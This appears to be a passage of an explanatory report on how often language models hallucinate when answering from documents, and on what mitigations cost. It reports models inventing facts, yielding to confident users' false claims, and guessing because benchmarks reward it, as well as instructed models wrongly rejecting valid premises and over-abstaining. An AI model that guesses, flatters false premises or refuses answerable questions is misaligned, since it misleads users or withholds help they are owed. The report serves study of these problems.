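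When researchers altered a value in a passage, models generally adopted it less often the further it was from their own answer. Models also followed the text more often when they had given their own answer a low probability. For example, GPT-4o answered from memory that the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 20 mg. It answered 30 mg after reading the original passage, which gave that dose, and 45 mg when the researchers changed the passage to 45. When they changed it to 300, GPT-4o answered 20 mg again.

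| Model | Passage wrong, memory right: followed the passage | Passage wrong, memory right: kept to memory | Passage right, memory wrong: followed the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 59% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 44% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 39% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 21% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 33% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 24% | 84% |

Wu and colleagues count it as an error when a model adopts a wrong value from a passage, and Claude Opus does best on this measure. GPT-4o followed the wrong passages about twice as often as Claude Opus, so it would score higher on faithfulness to the passage.

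Whether a model should repeat or correct a figure that looks wrong depends on the document. A shop's policy sets the shop's return period, so if it gives customers 300 days, a model that "corrects" this to 30 misinforms them. A web page about olanzapine doesn't set the safe dose. If a typing error turned 30 mg into 300, a model that repeated it could harm a patient. The text alone may not show which kind of document it is, so the operator has to tell the model.

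Studies disagree widely about how often models follow a text that contradicts their memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, a May 2026 paper, compares two of them and attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. In a 2021 study that swapped names in passages, models answered from memory 47% of the time. In a 2024 study that used fluent passages supporting the false answer, models followed the text 96% of the time. Even a strong recent model can be misled by convincing false text. In a test the paper cites, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that called for its own knowledge, but 33.7% when it received plausible text that contradicted that knowledge.

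Facts that change over time seem to cause the opposite problem. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), based on a conference talk, reports that supplied text changes models' answers least when the question is about such facts. A chatbot could therefore give an outdated visa fee or tax rate even when the document it was given contains the current one.

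Memory can also help a model read a document even when the memory doesn't supply the answer. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names, numbers and dates in the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles with invented ones, but kept the structure of the texts and questions. All nine models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, got fewer reasoning questions right on the invented versions. GPT-OSS-20B's score fell by 7 points, and the largest drop on any one type of question was 15.7 points, for a small OLMo model. The models rarely gave the real-world answer by mistake, so they weren't just repeating remembered answers.

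A company's contracts mention many people and products that the model never encountered in training, so an error rate measured on Wikipedia articles may be too low for them. Roig's generated leases and staff evaluations avoid this problem because their facts are invented, so the model didn't encounter them in training either.

### Questions that assume something false

Suppose a customer asks, "How do I print my free return label?" when the shop's policy doesn't mention labels. This is harder than an ordinary probe question, because the customer assumes the label exists and a good answer has to correct her.

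*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on questions taken partly from satirical news. The models had no documents, so this was a test of factuality. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. One answer named Italy and described a nonexistent confidential agreement between the French and Italian leaders.

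Giskard, which sells tools for testing AI systems, announced the second version of its Phare benchmark in *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025). The announcement reports that GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro resisted hallucination little or no better than models from 18 months earlier. Models that reason before answering were better at rejecting false claims that the user stated openly, but had no significant advantage on leading questions or subtle false premises. One likely reason is that a user who asks "Is it true that returns are free?" wants the claim checked, while a user who asks "How do I print my free return label?" assumes it is true and wants help with something else.

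Researchers also disagree about what counts as a good answer when a question contains a false premise. In an example from *RefusalBench* (2025), a user asks for the CEO of "InnoTech, the Google subsidiary". The text names the CEO, but Google doesn't own the company. The benchmark accepts the name alone as correct. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) would fail the same answer, because its rules require the model to decline or challenge the false premise. The stricter rule makes more sense for a support chatbot when the customer's mistake could cost them money.

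Telling a model to look for false premises can make it object to questions that have none. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) describes a trial with Llama 3.1 8B on 120 questions with a false premise and 120 without. When told to challenge premises, the model objected to 74% of the questions with a false premise and 57% of those without. In one case it denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic. At those rates, if 5% of users' questions had a false premise, about 94% of the model's objections would be to questions without one. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and larger models may be better at telling which questions have false premises.

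### Brief answers and confident users

Le Jeune and colleagues also tested whether instructions and tone change how well models resist false information. To test instructions, they asked each model the satirical questions with either neutral instructions or a request to answer briefly, such as "in a few words". To test tone, they presented conspiracy theories, medical myths and other false claims in different tones, such as unsure ("Could it be true that") or very confident ("I firmly believe that"). Three large models judged the answers by majority vote.

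Asking for brevity made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse, by up to 20%. Confident users made 10 of them significantly worse, by up to 15%. The table shows which models each condition affected.

| | Worse with confident users | No significant effect of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Worse when told to be brief** | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1, DeepSeek V3 (0324), Grok 2 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick |
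| **No significant effect of brevity** | GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 (original), Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 Max | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B |

All three Claude models held up against confident users but did worse when told to be brief, so passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the other. A finding of "no significant effect" also doesn't rule out an effect, because each model gave about 440 answers with each kind of instruction, and a 5-point drop could easily fail to reach significance in a sample of that size.

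*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) attributes the effect of asking for short answers to the length of a good rebuttal, which usually takes more words than going along with the question. That can't be the whole explanation, because "There is no such agreement" is only five words. The model may also treat a request for a short answer as a demand for a direct one. GPT-5.2 seems to have done something similar when OpenAI asked it for an integer from a missing chart.

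The drops that Phare reports are for questions based on satire, so these results don't show that short answers are less accurate in general. On an ordinary question with a good document, a shorter answer makes fewer claims and has fewer chances to be wrong.

Phare also includes requests in which the user leaves out a detail the model needs in order to use a piece of software, such as a person's age. Models tended to invent the missing value when they should have asked for it, and such omissions lowered their accuracy more than any other flaw in the requests. According to Berenstein, only Google's Gemini models had improved much at using such software by December 2025.

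### Information that arrives in pieces

In a conversation, users often supply missing details later. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user says how many snowballs he needs, how many he makes per hour and how many melt.

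The scores of 15 models across six tasks fell by an average of 39% when the information was spread over several messages. They fell by only about 5% when the models got all the pieces in a single message, so most of the drop came from spreading out the information rather than rewording it.

In the task most like document analysis, models answered a query by summarising about 20 documents, with citations. The score, out of 100, combines how much of the relevant information the summary covers with how accurately it cites the sources.

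| Model | Complete request | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 30.7 | 30.4 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29.3 | 28.9 | 23.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o | 23.9 | 23.9 | 10.6 |
| Command A | 24.3 | 21.3 | 4.9 |

A summary can score lower because it left things out, so the scores aren't hallucination rates. But Laban and Hayashi found that models often answered too early, made assumptions about missing details and then relied on their own wrong answers.

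A further experiment supports this explanation. At the end of some conversations, the simulated user repeated all the information in one message. GPT-4o then scored 77% on four of the tasks, up from 59% without the reminder. It scored 91% when it got the same information in one message with no earlier conversation. The remaining 14-point difference must come from the earlier conversation, which included the model's own wrong answers.

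Results also became less predictable. For the same instruction, the gap between a model's good and bad runs (its 90th and 10th percentiles) averaged about 50 points. GPT-4o still had a gap of about 30 points with the temperature set to 0, so testing each conversation once could give a misleading result.

Few real users reveal exactly one detail per message, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did worse even when the information came in only two pieces. The simulated users always provided every necessary detail in the end, which made the test easier than real conversations.

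In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) repeated the experiment with retrieval and some newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.6 27B. They took 750 questions that each required several facts, turned them into conversations, and ran 1.5 million simulations with ten models and seven search methods. They scored each answer by how closely its words matched the correct answer.

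| What the system searched for | Average score out of 100 | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| The complete question | 43.6 | |
| All the user's messages so far | 38.5 | 11.7% |
| Only the latest message | 36.5 | 16.3% |

Using only the latest message as the search query usually did worse, probably because follow-up messages leave out details given earlier. For example, a customer asking about a refund for a jacket might add "What if I bought it in the sale?", which mentions neither the jacket nor the refund. Handa and Azad identify two kinds of failure. With some search methods, much of the drop in score came from rewording the question as a series of clues, even when the system got all the clues at once. With others, the search found the evidence over several messages but the model failed to combine it. The search method that did best on complete questions lost the most points in conversation,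 so a company can't rely on single-question tests alone to choose a search method.

The losses are much smaller than the 39% in the 2025 study, but that doesn't show that models have improved. The new test requires short factual answers, while the old one included tasks such as writing code. The new score also counts the best answer in each conversation, so an earlier wrong answer doesn't lower it, even though a customer might already have acted on that answer.

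### Real and simulated users

Simulated users may also be too well behaved to show how often assistants hallucinate with real people. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations between people and AI assistants with 1,856 in which a model played the user. The users were planning trips, meals, gifts or ways to learn a skill. Annotators flagged significantly more hallucinations in the conversations with real people, both per conversation and per response.

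The researchers suggest that real users asked for more specific information than simulated users did, such as weather forecasts and links to courses, and that the assistants often didn't have it. That is plausible, but the two groups of conversations also differed in other ways. Real users flagged hallucinations in their own conversations, while other annotators checked the simulated ones. Real users talked to a mix of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, while simulated users talked only to GPT models.

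The assistants' responses to real people were also 2.6 times as long, averaging about 1,308 tokens compared with 496. Length alone could produce a large difference in the error rate per response.

The study's evidence on how users behaved is clearer. Real users wrote an average of 37 tokens per message, while simulated users wrote 178. The model classifying the conversations rated almost all the simulated users as polite, but only 5% of the real ones. Simulated users also praised the assistant's answers in nearly every conversation, while most real users gave no feedback. Tests that use only simulated users will therefore include too few short, blunt messages. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does before releasing a model, keeps the users' own wording.

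### One support question asked in three ways

The shop in the earlier example accepts returns of unused items within 30 days but allows only exchanges for sale items. A customer has an unworn jacket that she bought in the sale and received two weeks ago. However she words her question, the right answer is that she can exchange the jacket but can't get a refund.

| How she asks | What she writes | A likely mistake |
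|---|---|---|
| Clearly | "I bought a jacket in your sale. It arrived two weeks ago and I haven't worn it. Can I get a refund?" | Applying the general rule and missing the exception |
| With a false premise | "I'm returning an unworn jacket from your sale that came two weeks ago. When will I get my refund?" | "Within 10 business days." |
| In pieces | She asks whether she can return an unworn jacket for a refund, then adds that it came two weeks ago, and finally that it was in the sale. | Sticking to the "yes" it gave before she mentioned the sale |

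The mistake in the second row is especially hard to catch because the policy does promise refunds within 10 business days. A judge that compares the reply with the policy but ignores the customer's message would mark the reply as supported.

Suppose 60% of customers' questions are clear, 15% have a false premise and 25% are spread over several messages. If the chatbot gets 2%, 10% and 6% of these wrong, respectively, its overall error rate is 4.2%, more than twice the 2% that a test with only clear questions would show. The company can estimate the mix by reading a sample of its conversations, and test the chatbot on each kind of question separately.

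## Which measures lower the rate in use, and what do they cost?

Most ways of reducing fabrication also reduce the number of correct answers. In one test, four leading models from 2025 answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. They gave one-third to two-thirds fewer wrong answers, but also 3 to 13 fewer correct answers per 100 questions. Deleting unsupported claims from finished answers removed more hallucination than rewriting them did, but it removed over a third of the text. A company can rule out invented text by sending only approved replies, though customers may get a reply to a different question.

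### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because most tests reward it. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it guesses, and no chance if it says it doesn't know. Developers use test scores to choose between versions of a model, so they tend to choose the version that guesses. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful.

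Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The tester picks a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t, so the model should answer only when it is more than t confident. A wrong answer costs 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2.)

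OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) summarises the argument and reports two small models' results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three columns apply the formula to 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, t = 0 | Score, t = 0.5 | Score, t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |

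With no penalty, o4-mini scores 2 points higher, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses the order. At t = 0.75, a model that abstained on every question would score 0, which is higher than both. That comparison is a little unfair to the two models, because neither was told about a penalty.

The argument for penalising wrong answers applies to guesses, but many errors in document work aren't guesses. When Claude and GPT-4.1 calculated a fund's investment from the full price of a shopping centre and overlooked the mortgage, there was no obvious sign that the result was wrong. A penalty encourages a model to abstain only if it can detect that it might be wrong.

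### How much the leading models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that penalises guessing. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

The firm's "hallucination rate" has an unusual denominator. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, it is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't correct, including abstentions. By this definition, o4-mini's rate on SimpleQA would be 99% (75 ÷ 76) and gpt-5-thinking-mini's would be 33% (26 ÷ 78). Artificial Analysis reported these rates for newer models in October and November 2026:

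| Model | Guessed, as a share of questions it couldn't answer correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest is wrong on 10% of all questions. A low rate also doesn't make a model useful. The tiny model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates, at 8%, and a model that knew nothing could score 0% by always abstaining. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, at 67. It gets 79% of questions right, so it must be wrong on about 12% and guess on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly.

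These results show that accuracy-only tests, Kalai and colleagues' explanation for guessing, can't be the whole cause. The developers all face much the same public leaderboards, but some of their models guess about 15 times as often as others. Guessing less doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% to 51% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly. Developers can also reward abstention directly during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

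AA-Omniscience gives models no documents, so it measures factuality, not faithfulness to a source. A model that guesses at an obscure fact may still notice that a contract has no clause about pets. When figures were missing from HALC-Bench's long documents, GPT-5.5 avoided inventing them 98% of the time, while its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a 92% guessing rate on AA-Omniscience. The comparison is only suggestive because the models differ, but a model's AA-Omniscience rate alone isn't enough to judge whether it suits document work.

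### Telling a model when to abstain

An operator can tell a model to abstain when unsure. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with such an instruction on 50 questions. The models never answered when they should have abstained, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. LinkedIn did not see this trade-off in 100 replayed conversations, where stricter instructions came with more complete answers.

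Stating a numerical threshold works less well. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on 500 short factual questions without documents. When the prompt stated a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, the threshold had almost no effect. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it.

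Larger models do better. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that four leading models abstained more as the confidence threshold for answering rose, but still answered too often. With penalties of 3 and 9 points per wrong answer, all four scored below zero.

Software can apply the threshold instead. In Moon's version, the model answers every question and then judges whether its own answer is correct. The software uses questions with known answers to convert that judgement into a probability, and withholds any answer whose probability is below the threshold. The table shows results per 100 questions, calculated from Moon's averages.

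| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 47 | up to 53 |
| "I abstain" line, t = 0.5 | 6 | 1 |
| Software threshold, t = 0.5 | 32 | 14 |
| Software threshold, t = 0.75 | 14 | 3 |

The software threshold lets the operator choose how many correct answers to give up, which the "I abstain" line doesn't allow. But setting it up requires known answers to questions like the ones users will ask. When Moon set it up with one collection of questions and applied it to another at t = 0.75, it did worse than abstaining on everything. For document questions, a similar system by Joren and colleagues also uses a label for whether the retrieved text is sufficient.

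Moon also trained a model to abstain and then added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, the share of questions it answered rose from 1% to more than 90%. Operators often add instructions like this for style, so they need to test abstention with the live chatbot's full instructions.

### Asking twice

Another way to find doubtful answers is to ask the model the same question again. Kalai and colleagues (2026) test a simple version of this on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. The model writes two independent answers and then judges whether they agree. It returns the first answer if they do and abstains otherwise.

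| | Right: one answer | Right: asked twice | Wrong: one answer | Wrong: asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the four models, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. It needs three calls to the model instead of one, though the first two can run at the same time.

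Checking whether a model gives the same answer twice probably removes fewer errors from document work than from SimpleQA. The check can catch a guessed date because the model will often guess differently the second time. In document work, a model can repeat the same error because the help page it reads is outdated or because it misreads a table the same way both times.

### Deleting, replacing or rewriting unsupported claims

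Abstaining discards the whole answer, even if only one claim in it is wrong. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) compared three ways of repairing part of an answer. They used a trained detector to pick 916 suspicious answers from RAGTruth and split them into 7,926 claims. A checking model, Qwen-2.5-32B, then estimated the probability that the source supported each claim. They tried to repair the claims with a probability below 50%.

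One source reported that a woman "could be sentenced to 15 years in prison". The answer said she was arrested on March 26, which wasn't in the source, and could face 15 years. Deletion removed the whole claim, including the correct prison term. Replacement used the source's wording instead. Rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison." If a replacement or rewrite failed a second check, the system tried a simpler repair or deleted the claim.

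Three models judged the answers before and after repair. The table shows how far the share of answers with a hallucination fell, in percentage points.

| | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: Qwen-2.5-32B | 39.2 | 31.7 | 28.4 |
| Judge: Llama-3.1-70B | 26.1 | 22.3 | 20.9 |
| Judge: Gemma-2-27B | 4.3 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Text kept | 64% | 75% | 80% |

All three judges ranked deletion first, but their estimates of the improvement differed so much that no single figure is reliable. Gemma marked nearly every answer as hallucinated both before and after repair, so it recorded little improvement. After deletion, each judge still found a hallucination in more than half of the answers.

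The repairs also changed a lot of text that was probably fine. Human annotators had found no errors in 176 of the 916 answers, but the system edited 83.5% of those. Where the researchers could match a claim sent for repair to the human labels, it contained a marked error only 40% of the time. Some of the other claims may also have been wrong, since Yu and colleagues found that RAGTruth's annotators missed many errors. Nobody asked people which version they preferred, and the amount of text kept doesn't measure quality. In one case, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence about its menu, which counted as keeping the content.

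False alarms would be a bigger problem in a chatbot that rarely makes things up. The checker caught 86% of the claims with marked errors and wrongly flagged 27% of the others. If 2% of a chatbot's claims were unsupported, deleting every flagged claim would remove about 17 unsupported claims and 266 supported ones out of every 1,000. The true ratio would probably be better, because the tested answers were unusually suspicious and the labels incomplete. A company would still want a much more accurate checker before using it to edit every reply.

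### Sending only approved replies

A company can also stop the model from writing replies. *RAL2M* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for services in which a person has to approve every reply in advance. The system finds the approved question closest to the customer's, and five small models vote on whether the stored reply fits. Another model, trained on past questions, weights the votes by how reliable each voter tends to be on similar questions. The customer gets either the approved reply or a fallback such as "I don't know".

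The system can't invent a policy, but it can send the wrong reply. Hong and colleagues created 82,606 simulated questions, half of which resembled an approved question but asked for something different. They used 70% for training and tested the system on the other 30%.

| | Correct decisions | Accepted a wrong match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 55.7% | 61.3% |
| Majority vote of five small models | 60.2% | 49.2% |
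| RAL2M | 70.7% | 13.9% |
| Debate between models | 59.7% | 1.1% |

The second column is a share of only those cases in which the stored reply didn't fit. Debate looks safest because it rejected almost everything. The paper's other figures imply that Debate sent the approved reply for only about 7% of the questions that had one, compared with roughly half for RAL2M. The test was designed to be hard, so a shop whose customers mostly ask standard questions should see better results.

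Prewritten replies can still mislead customers if the chatbot chooses the wrong one. A customer who returns a sale jacket because the chatbot sent the approved reply about full-price items is no better off than if it had invented an answer. T-Tech's older support bot also used prewritten replies, and assessors found errors in far more of its conversations than in those of the agent that wrote its own replies. Prewritten replies also can't tell a customer that she has 16 days left, or combine the return rule with the sale exception unless somebody has written that combination. Staff have to update the replies whenever a policy changes. The method makes most sense where sending an unapproved sentence breaks the rules, as it can in banking or healthcare.

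### Relying on people to catch errors

Many companies put a warning under the chat window and leave the checking to users. According to the consulting firm Analysis Group (2026), O'Laughlin, Blanchard and Garvey reviewed research on this and distinguish three things that studies often confuse: skepticism (realising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (acting on it). A customer may doubt a chatbot's claim that she has 60 days to return a jacket but never open the returns page. Or she may open the page, misread it and send the jacket back on day 45.

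There seems to be little published evidence of how often ordinary users notice invented answers or open the citations. The evidence from people with more reason to look isn't encouraging. RAGTruth's annotators missed many of the errors they were looking for, and physicians in California left some AI-written notes unedited, although those notes may have needed no changes.

Citations make checking quicker, but a reader still has to confirm that the source supports the claim. In Fan and colleagues' tests, many citations led to real sources that didn't support the claim.

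Staff can review replies before customers see them, but at the four minutes per example that Seo and colleagues' reviewers needed, 1,000 replies would take 67 hours. An automatic judge can shorten this by flagging the replies that staff should check. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 replies are wrong, and the judge is as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash was on K-FinHallu's planted errors. It would flag about 139 replies, including 34 of the wrong ones, and reviewing those 139 would take about nine hours. The other six wrong replies would reach customers, along with any that the reviewers missed.

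### Comparing the costs

This table shows each measure's drawbacks, but readers can't use it to rank the measures because the studies used different models, questions and definitions of error. Most of the studies don't report how long a user would wait for an answer.

| Measure | Errors removed | Correct material lost | Delay and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I abstain" line (small models) | Wrong answers fell from up to 53% to 1% | Right answers fell from 47% to 6% | Almost none |
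| Software threshold at 0.5 (small models) | Wrong answers fell from up to 53% to 14% | Right answers fell from 47% to 32% | An extra query per answer, and labelled questions |
| Asking twice | A third to two-thirds of wrong answers | 3 to 13 points of accuracy | Three model calls per question |
| Deleting claims | 4 to 39 points, depending on the judge | 36% of the text | A check of every claim |
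| Rewriting claims | 2 to 28 points, depending on the judge | 20% of the text | A check of every claim, then a rewrite and a second check |
| Approved replies only | All invented text, but 14% of wrong matches still got through | Roughly half of the questions with an approved reply got the fallback | Several model calls, and constant upkeep |
| Staff review of flagged replies | At most 84% in the example above | Few, if reviewers judge well | About four minutes per flagged reply |

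Whether asking twice is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Suppose a correct reply saves a shop $4 of staff time, a wrong one costs it $12 in refunds and complaints, and an abstention passes the customer to a person at no extra cost. A wrong answer then costs three times what a right one saves, which is the penalty at t = 0.75. If the chatbot performed as Gemini 3 Pro did on SimpleQA, asking once would lose the shop $52 per 100 questions (71 × $4 − 28 × $12). Asking twice would save it $136 (61 × $4 − 9 × $12), minus the price of the extra calls. If a wrong answer cost only $1, asking once would save more, $256 compared with $235.
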